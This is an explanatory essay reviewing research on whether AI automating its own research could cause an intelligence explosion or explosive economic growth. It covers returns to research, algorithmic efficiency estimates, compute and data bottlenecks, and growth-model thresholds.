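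Ord doubts that assumption and shows how much depends on it. Suppose faster computers do the research that makes computers faster, so the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time computers are infinitely fast. If no doubling can take less than a month, the speed never becomes infinite. It ends up doubling every month, or rising about 4,000-fold a year, until it hits some other limit.

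Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per round can shrink to nothing. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI takes over the work and shortens each round, then continue at a fast but constant percentage rate, and finally level off near a ceiling. The rate in the middle phase stays constant only if each round improves AI by the same percentage, which is an assumption. If that percentage kept rising, growth would keep accelerating even with rounds of fixed length, though it could never become infinite in finite time.

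Adding researchers can't always shorten a round of self-improvement. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. In the usual equation for research progress, by contrast, enough research effort at any moment can make progress arbitrarily fast.

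Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort people and machines can usefully combine at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise that ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual result still holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

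Copies of an AI model may be easy to coordinate at first, but Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, to find the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

A speed limit of this kind would give steady growth even with r above 1, so it would not need the coincidence that fixed computing requires. But that growth is unlikely to be 2 percent, because the limit would depend on how long it takes to train models, run experiments and coordinate the work. None of these has any obvious connection with the historical growth of income.

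## Is AI research improving itself fast enough?

AI research is probably not improving itself fast enough yet, although the estimates are close to the threshold. If computing power is fixed, AI progress speeds up only when the returns to research, r, are above 1. Most central estimates of r for AI software lie between 0.8 and 2. But they come from years when AI companies were adding chips and staff very quickly, and r would probably be lower without that growth.

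### Inputs that multiply every year

Like other fields, AI has needed exponentially growing inputs to keep up its pace, but its inputs have grown far faster. The computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Much of this growth comes from higher spending. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and hardware investment about 2.5-fold.

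Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that leading AI companies also doubled or tripled their staff each year between 2023 and 2025. At the tripling rate, staff would grow 23-fold in less than three years, an increase that took American research effort more than 80 years.

Most of an AI company's research computing goes into looking for improvements. In 2024, final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model.

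The gains look modest next to these inputs when measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into one score. A tenfold increase in training computing goes with a rise of about 15 points. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of computing across many orders of magnitude, so each further point takes about 17 percent more computing than the last, and a gain of 30 points takes about a hundred times as much.

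An index point has no natural meaning, however, and measuring ability in another unit gives a different result. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in 50 percent of attempts. Tadepalli notes that the best models' time horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Measured this way, ability grew exponentially, as did the inputs. Neither scale directly measures how much AI research a model can do, which is what matters for self-improvement.

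### How fast does algorithmic efficiency rise?

Better algorithms and data let developers train equally capable models with less computing. Using data on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a model to a given level halved every 8.4 months, a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 2.7-fold a year. Most later estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

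Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, gives the tenfold figure in his Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. It is his best guess, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to 50-fold, and includes improvements made after a model's initial training. At the low end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt past improvements one by one in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and could account for a gain of 2.1-fold a year. An earlier version of their work, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, gave 1.5-fold for small models.

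The range is wide partly because the data are poor. The simplest method picks a level of ability and tracks the least computing any model needed to reach it each year. Usually only a few models are suitable, so one unusual case can ruin the estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch index, warns that careless use of this method could produce an estimated gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, in a single year.

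The alternative is to fit one statistical model to many AI systems. Ho's 2024 study did this, but it assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could be badly misleading, and Ho concedes that true growth might be up to nine times slower than the study found.

The estimates also measure different things. The computing needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025.

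MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figure, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This is a measure of how quickly developers learn to match abilities that others have already reached. They can do this partly by distillation, which is training a small model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the training computing. Because distillation requires an existing larger model, MIRI's figure probably overstates how fast the best models improve.

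### Software progress against research effort

The most direct way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their main evidence came from image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI had measured effort by the number of researchers and estimated an r of 1.4 for this field, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4.

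Central estimates of r for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. As a rough check, Eth and Davidson also looked at algorithms in general. The typical family became 28 percent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent, which implies an r of 4.

These figures mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better prompts and tools. They also leave out abilities that earlier models lacked entirely. Eth and Davidson thought correcting each omission might double r, and settled on a best guess of 1 to 4. They then cut the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because growth in computing power had probably helped researchers find past improvements. All these adjustments are judgements rather than measurements,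 and the last one moves much of the range below 1.

An r below 1 would still allow a burst of fast progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. Models use about half a million tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so expert-level AI with similar computing needs could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, but leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which this extra labour cuts the doubling time of software to one month. Even with an r of 0.7, which makes each doubling take 35 percent longer than the last, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

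Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three uncertainty ranges extend well below 1. If r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

That timing is based on average values of 1.40 for lambda and 1.01 for beta. The lambda value is odd because duplicated work would push it below 1. If lambda is 1 and beta is low enough to give the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes almost two years instead.

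### How much more research does a better model do?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback loop is today, while people still do much of the research. They multiply three numbers:

returns to research × index points per unit of efficiency × research effort per index point

The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of two numbers is above 1. The first number, the returns to research, is 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The second number is based on the Epoch index, which rises by about 0.065 points with one percent more computing. Assuming that one percent more efficiency has the same effect, the second number is 6.5 (0.065 divided by 0.01).

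The third number is the hard one to measure, so they calculate how large it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each additional index point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent, because 15 percent more effort raises efficiency by 15 percent, which adds one more point. If a point raised effort by less than that, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last.

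They then roughly compare this with experience at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about a 12-fold gain over those 16 points.

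Even the 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues believe that staff overestimated the gain, and the survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Labour is also only part of research effort. If it accounts for a third of the cost and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 1, a fourfold rise in labour productivity increases research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point.

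The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of that growth, still assuming that research effort triples each year. The percentages are continuously compounded.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
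| 2.1-fold | 0.68 | 23% |
| Threefold | 1.0 | 15% |
| Sixfold | 1.6 | 9% |
| Tenfold | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the 9 percent gain would already exceed the threshold. The adjusted figure of 3 percent falls short in every row, so a self-sustaining acceleration seems unlikely to have begun. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

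### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli asks where these trends would lead if they continued, using a model with two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research each unit of computing yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs returns above 1 for both.

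To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli pools four studies and finds that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers grow about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, in logarithms, is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, which is barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its METR time horizon, and uses 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year in logarithms, and better software accounts for about 46 percent of that. The capability returns are then

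(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) = about 3.5

Here 1.31 measures how quickly long tasks become rare, and 0.61 is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Tadepalli's own figure is 3.45, and the difference is due to rounding.

METR chose its tasks to test AI, so their lengths may be a poor guide to how researchers spend their time. If long tasks are more common in real research, a longer time horizon automates less of the work. But replacing 1.31 with 0.52, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, still gives capability returns of about 1.4. A more serious problem may be that AI often fails at short tasks when they are poorly defined.

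Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs within plausible ranges. Progress accelerated in 49 percent of them. That share depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it is not the probability that progress will accelerate. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of simulations. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth where efficiency grew fastest.

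The efficiency returns would also be lower if research effort included more than staff, which is all Tadepalli counts. Cunningham and colleagues include computing and assume that research effort triples each year. At that rate, the same efficiency gain would give returns of 0.84.

The two studies are compatible, because AI can add too little research to sustain an acceleration today and still add enough later, when it does most research tasks. However, Tadepalli's model includes the computing that runs AI researchers but omits the computing they would need for experiments, which could limit progress more.

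### Can AI labour replace experiments?

AI researchers can propose any number of changes to a training method, but they may have to train models to find out which ones work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

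Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu used the size of this response to estimate an elasticity of substitution between computing and labor of 2.58. If that estimate is right, a large increase in the number of AI researchers could make up for a fixed number of chips.

But as models grow, useful experiments may have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu also measured computing by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. By this measure, the estimated elasticity was about zero, which means that extra labour adds nothing without more experiments. If the elasticity is below 1 and computing is fixed, progress accelerates only if beta is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Nearly all the evidence from other fields suggests that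 they get harder to find.

The data are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong.

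More efficient algorithms would reduce the computing that experiments need. Eth and Davidson point out that if a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, any researcher could run experiments of that size. But developers would also use the better algorithms to build more capable models. Suppose a company has enough computing for 100 test runs, each using one percent of the computing in its largest training run. If algorithms become ten times more efficient, every run, including the largest, can do what used to take ten times as much computing, but the company can still run only 100 tests at one percent of the largest run's size.

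The limit would loosen if researchers could learn more from smaller tests. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If everyone can already do this, it increases the number of useful experiments once but doesn't keep increasing it. For AI labour to overcome the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, or at choosing which experiments to run. AI could also catch faulty experiments before they start and stop others as soon as their results are clear.

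### Gains that appear only at large scale

Increases in computing power may have produced some of the efficiency gains that researchers attribute to better ideas. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Multiplying the gains from each improvement gives a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but together the improvements made training only 7.9 times more efficient, because some of them overlapped.

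Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improved faster with more computing than the older LSTM design. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach one level of performance, and about a 29th to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they estimated that efficiency had risen 3,360-fold since 2012. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed a factor of only 2.6.

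Much of the measured progress came from using two discoveries at ever larger scales. The measured rate also depends on which model is the baseline. In one example, newer models become 63 percent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but don't improve relative to an ordinary transformer.

This could sharply reduce estimates of r for a world with fixed computing. The 2.6-fold gain over 11 years is only 9 percent a year. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, that rate gives an r of about 0.1. The fall in the cost of running models at a fixed test score alone gives about 1.4. Tadepalli's 1.07 is partly an average of these very different numbers.

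An r of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic, because it leaves out most improvements in data and everything developers do after initial training. Even with fixed computing, a successor to the transformer could bring a large one-off gain by being far more efficient at today's scale. Researchers may also have found methods suited to large models because they expected computing to grow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers might have looked for other kinds of improvement if computing had been fixed.

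The extrapolation is risky because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. According to Epoch AI, an earlier version of the work extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of computing. Epoch AI also notes that AI improved during the year before the essay without much growth in training computing, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

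A lack of computing may limit the search for new algorithms as well as their benefits. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and test. An idea that would help at large scale could look useless in a small experiment, and AI researchers with a fixed amount of computing might have no way to discover their mistake.

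### Is data the limit?

Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data. If training efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China, would be nearly a million times more efficient to train than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet according to Epoch AI's essay, their designs are not very different. Developers have meanwhile moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and examples written by other models. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025.

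Some of these gains can't be repeated. For example, developers gain little from filtering the worst text out of their training data a second time. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to support the current pace beyond 2028, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite.

AI can produce some of the missing data. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem, check the answer and learn from the result. Much of AI research also allows quick tests, so a shortage of data may slow it less than it slows fields such as biology, where feedback takes longer and costs more. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms while improving more slowly at other work.

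### What the reports of faster research measure

AI companies have published many figures on how they use AI in research, but most measure how much work AI does rather than how much faster AI improves. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Writing code is only part of the research, and the value of code varies. The number of lines each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while staff reported only a fourfold gain in productivity.

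A better measure is the share of research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. At Anthropic this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, and the size of that change in five months is more striking than the level. If the mix of tasks stays the same, staff freed from 26 percent of their work can get about 35 percent more done. The full gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people still supervise closely.

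Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests that AI's contribution is no longer limited to writing code, but the comparison doesn't show how well AI would choose a research programme whose results take months to appear.

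OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. This measures how much computing the company was willing to devote to AI labour, not what the labour achieved. It is also hard to interpret without the starting share, since a rise from 0.01 to 1 percent and one from 0.5 to 50 percent would both be 100-fold.

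Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very-high-effort pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. This measure is closer to output, but it covers software development rather than research on better models. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

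Google says its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or research ideas. That shows wide adoption, but not how much AI speeds up the work. Whitfill and Wu report a measured gain from an earlier system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the field makes that much progress in about three days. The result shows that the feedback loop exists, but AlphaEvolve dates from 2025, so it provides little evidence of how strong the loop is now.

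In a METR survey published in May 2026, which included people outside the leading companies, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Such self-reports can be wrong, and a METR study in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the earlier result is more useful as a reason for caution about self-reports than as an estimate of AI's current effect. If labour is a third of research costs, doubling its productivity would raise research effort by about 26 percent.

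METR's time horizon, which measures the ability of the models themselves, has been growing faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that it originally doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. That could be an early sign of self-improvement, but computing and staff were also growing quickly. A longer time horizon also doesn't mean an equally large increase in useful research. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains had not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

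Forecasters also considered a sharp acceleration possible but unlikely. In August 2025, METR asked whether the growth rate of effective computing, which combines training computing with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was a 20 percent chance among AI experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. These forecasts predate most of the gains reported in 2026.

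An experiment inside an AI company could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing for experiments, with AI supplying the extra labour to keep costs down. If teams with ten times the AI labour but the same computing found improvements much faster, computing for experiments would limit progress less than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

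## Could faster AI research accelerate the whole economy?

AI research could accelerate the whole economy even if software progress can't keep accelerating on its own. Better AI can also help design chips and produce ordinary goods, and the extra income can pay for more computing. Davidson and colleagues combine these feedback loops in one model, in which automating 13 percent of tasks throughout the economy is enough to make growth explosive. That figure depends heavily on chips continuing to improve as cheaply as they have in the past, and on the need for human work never limiting growth.

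### Why income builds machines but not people

An economy in which people do the work already has one feedback loop. Higher output lets businesses buy more machines, which raise output further. But the loop is weak because the machines need workers. If 40 percent of income goes to the owners of machines, 10 percent more machines raise output by about 4 percent. That pays for 4 percent more machines, which raise output by another 1.6 percent, and the increases soon become negligible.

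If machines could also do the workers' jobs, 10 percent more machines would raise output by 10 percent, which would pay for 10 percent more machines, and so on without end. Higher income used to increase the number of workers in a similar way, by raising the population, but it no longer does. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) attributes the acceleration of growth over the past 10,000 years to this feedback between income and population, and the steady growth of the leading economies over the past 150 years to its disappearance.

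### From software to chips and back

The 2026 model divides work into four sectors: producing goods and services, software research, hardware research, and general research, which covers all other technology. AI does some of the tasks in each. The amount of AI work depends on how much the economy spends on computing, how much computing a dollar buys, and how much work AI software does with each unit of computing.

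Suppose software researchers find a way to run an AI system on half the computing power. The same chips can then do twice as much AI work. Some of that work goes into chip design, so better chips arrive sooner. Those chips make AI work cheaper everywhere, including in software research, so the next software improvement also arrives sooner. Meanwhile, AI working in the rest of the economy raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips.

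Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, explain the turning point in terms of money. Growth is explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. In symbols, the condition is

fY + fS / betaS + fH / betaH + fA / ((1 − alpha) × betaA) > 1

Each f is the share of a sector's tasks that AI does. Y stands for production, S for software research, H for hardware research and A for general research. Alpha is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, so 1 − alpha is labour's share.

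To see where the condition comes from, suppose the amount of AI work rises by 1 percent. Output then rises by fY percent, once businesses have added the machines to go with it. Effort in software research rises by fS percent, which eventually improves software by fS / betaS percent, and chips improve by fH / betaH percent in the same way. General technology improves by fA / betaA percent, which raises output by that amount divided by labour's share, because better technology also leads businesses to invest in more machines. Higher output, better software and better chips each increase AI work in proportion, so the four effects add up. If they add up to more than 1 percent, each round of growth is larger than the last.

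### How much automation is enough?

Davidson and colleagues use a beta of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. With labour's share near 0.6, the condition becomes

fY + fS + 5 × fH + 0.54 × fA > 1

If AI does the same share of tasks in all four sectors, that share has to exceed 1 / 7.54, or 13 percent. If AI works only in software and hardware research, it has to do 17 percent of the tasks in each. In hardware research alone, 20 percent is enough.

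Automating any other sector alone would not make growth explosive. Automating all software research, or all production, brings the sum to exactly 1, which is not quite enough. Automating all general research, including every laboratory in medicine, farming and materials, brings it to only 0.54.

Automating a given share of production counts for almost twice as much as automating the same share of general research, which fits the argument of Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Hardware research is the exception, because it counts five times as much as production. (The column's figure is about ten times, but a beta of 0.2 gives five.) Hardware research also employs far fewer people than production, so automating a fifth of it would be a much smaller task than automating an eighth of the whole economy.

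AI completed 26 percent of research work at Anthropic in August 2026. That is twice the 13 percent threshold, but even if it were typical of all software research, it would add only 0.26 to the sum. The remaining 0.74 would have to come from other sectors, for example from AI doing 15 percent of hardware research.

Growth also speeds up well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that automating about 8 percent of tasks in every sector doubles the economy's long-run growth rate. Under the same equations, if the human workforce keeps growing, automating 10 percent of tasks almost quadruples long-run growth, and automating 12 percent raises it about ninefold. For the first few decades, an economy slightly below the threshold would look much like one slightly above it.

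### Six years to a singularity

In these models, a singularity is the moment when output becomes infinite. Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other three sectors. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. The sum in this case is about 1.33, of which software research contributes 1.0, hardware research 0.25, production 0.05 and general research 0.03.

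The simulated path takes only six years because it starts from recent trends in AI. According to the column, the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year. If every part of the loop began at a tenth of that speed, the same path would take about 60 years. The column describes the six-year result as a back-of-the-envelope calculation without bottlenecks and says an economy near the threshold might take many decades to get there.

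The result is also sensitive to the software estimate. If beta for software is 1.25 instead of 1, the sum falls to 1.13, and growth is still explosive but slower. If chips also stop improving, the sum falls to 0.88 and growth is no longer explosive. The earlier worry that software returns would be lower if computing power didn't grow matters less here, because computing power keeps growing in this model.

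Physical construction would probably slow the loops through chips and output. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), note that power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, not counting permits. They imagine automated factories that can each build another in two years. If three-quarters of them are always building more factories, the total grows 1.75-fold every two years, or about 32 percent a year. That would transform the economy, but it is slow compared with a doubling every seven months. 80,000 Hours, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, also expects the loops outside software to take five to 20 years rather than a few months.

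### If chips become harder to improve

Hardware accounts for 5 of the 7.54 in the condition, so the thresholds depend mostly on the estimate for chips. The table's values between 0.2 and 0.4 all appeared earlier as plausible readings of the chip data. The fourth row shows what would happen if chips were as hard to improve as technology in general.

| Beta for hardware | Share needed in all four sectors | Share needed in software and hardware research | Share needed in hardware research alone |
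|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 23% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 3.1 | 35% | 76% | Impossible |
| No further progress in chips | 39% | Impossible | Impossible |

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that the favourable figure for chips holds only if none of the improvement in chips came from progress in other industries. Much of it probably came from better lasers, lenses and chemicals. If half did, beta for the chip industry's own research is about 0.4, and hardware research alone would need 40 percent automation instead of 20. AI could offset some of this increase by speeding up progress in those other industries too.

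The estimate also assumes that Moore's law can continue. It is based on decades when chipmakers could keep shrinking transistors, and it leaves out most of the cost of increasingly expensive factories. An explosion that relied on better chips would need them to improve far beyond anything in that record, possibly with designs that don't exist yet. But the last row of the table shows that if chips never improved again, automating 39 percent of tasks everywhere would still be enough for an explosion, because the economy could go on buying more of the same chips.

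### When human work becomes the constraint

The thresholds also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the tasks AI does and the tasks people do. At that value, AI's tasks keep the same share of total costs however cheap AI becomes, so each 1 percent increase in AI work raises output by the same percentage.

If the elasticity is below 1, AI's share of costs falls as AI work becomes abundant. For example, suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and AI starts with 13 percent of tasks. If AI work increases tenfold while human work stays the same, AI's tasks account for only 1.5 percent of costs, and further AI work adds very little. The column calls this "endogenous dampening".

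Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as its level. In the example, AI starts out doing 13 percent of tasks. Just to keep its share of costs at 13 percent, it would have to do about 32 percent of tasks by the time AI work had grown tenfold, and about 60 percent by the time it had grown a hundredfold.

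The history of chip design is a reason to take this seriously. Engineers have used computers to lay out and test circuits for decades. If the automated work ever reached 20 percent of the cost of hardware research, an elasticity of 1 would imply that the economy crossed the threshold long ago. Perhaps the share was smaller, or the economy was too close to the threshold for anyone to notice. Computers may also have made the remaining human work the constraint.

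### The broader case for 30 percent growth

Economists' estimates of AI's overall effect differ enormously. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2 percent to American output over ten years with forecasts that world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year. Their model, which combines AI development with the wider economy, produces surges in growth more easily than they expected.

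In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the case for annual growth above 30 percent, which is roughly ten times the usual rate but doesn't require output to become infinite. The three arguments they give all depend on AI turning labour into something the economy can build.

An argument based on rising research costs gives a special case of the condition above, in which AI does all general research but AI software and chips stop improving. Growth is then explosive if 1 percent more machines of every kind, including AI, raises output by more than about 0.68 percent, which is 1 minus the economy-wide returns to research of 0.32. Today, 1 percent more machines raises output by about 0.4 percent. To reach 0.68 percent, AI would have to do about 46 percent of the work in production. Growth could therefore explode even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the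 historical rate, provided that machines do enough of this work.

Another argument does without better technology altogether. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an AI worker has to be for the economy to grow 30 percent a year simply by building more of them:

cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate that computing equal to a human brain would cost about $15,000, in which case a saving rate of 20 percent is enough. But estimates of the brain's computing are very uncertain. If it is ten times higher, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. Adding a $100,000 robot to the cheaper estimate raises the required saving rate to over 80 percent. Cheaper hardware would help, since they report that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, and a tenfold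 fall would take a little over eight years at that pace.

Even a one-off gain could produce several years of 30 percent growth. If people keep 10 percent of tasks, the elasticity is 0.5 and AI work on everything else is practically unlimited, output rises 100-fold. That is growth of 58 percent a year if the rise takes ten years, but only 12 percent if it takes 40. AI work was far from unlimited when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-level AI workers, fewer than the American workforce.

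### What might prevent it

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each of them unlikely or very unlikely to prevent 30 percent growth. The objection that land and energy must eventually run out is one of the easier ones to dismiss, because running out would end a boom but not stop it from starting. Only about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. If built-up land had to grow as fast as output, the economy could still grow by 30 percent a year for about 16 years before land ran out.

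The time needed to build factories and equipment is a more immediate problem. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year while it was catching up with richer countries, and peaked at about 15 percent. Growth of 30 percent would be twice China's peak rate, without foreign technology to copy. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could make this feasible by helping to build the equipment, which is plausible but has no precedent.

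Governments might also restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu respond by pointing to England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament repealed the bans by the 1840s. The comparison is imperfect because advanced AI depends on large data centres, which are harder to hide than a blueprint, though falling costs would gradually make restrictions harder to enforce.

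Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 percent growth this century about as likely as not if AGI arrives. They can rate every objection unlikely and still reach this estimate, because several small chances of failure add up. They don't simply multiply the odds, since many of the objections depend on how easily AI can replace human work. The even odds are their judgement rather than the output of a model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes their review and Davidson's earlier report as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn that they are extending growth models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

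### Automating research without production

Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of automation that forecasts often combine. If machines do all the production, growth rises sharply under almost any standard assumptions. Limited natural resources would slow this growth, but their owners receive less than 5 percent of income. If that share stays at 5 percent and technology keeps improving by 1 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent a year, because machines can build more machines. With income divided as it is today, the same technological progress produces growth of only about 1.5 percent a year.

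Automating research alone has a much smaller lasting effect. If returns to research are one-third, it raises long-run technology growth from one-third to one-half of the rate of population growth. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, technology would improve by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent.

The short-run effect could still be large. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. That would double the number of researchers in the world. The combined computing power of these chips has also been doubling about every ten months. A burst of research on that scale might produce the robots needed to automate production, and growth could then stay high.

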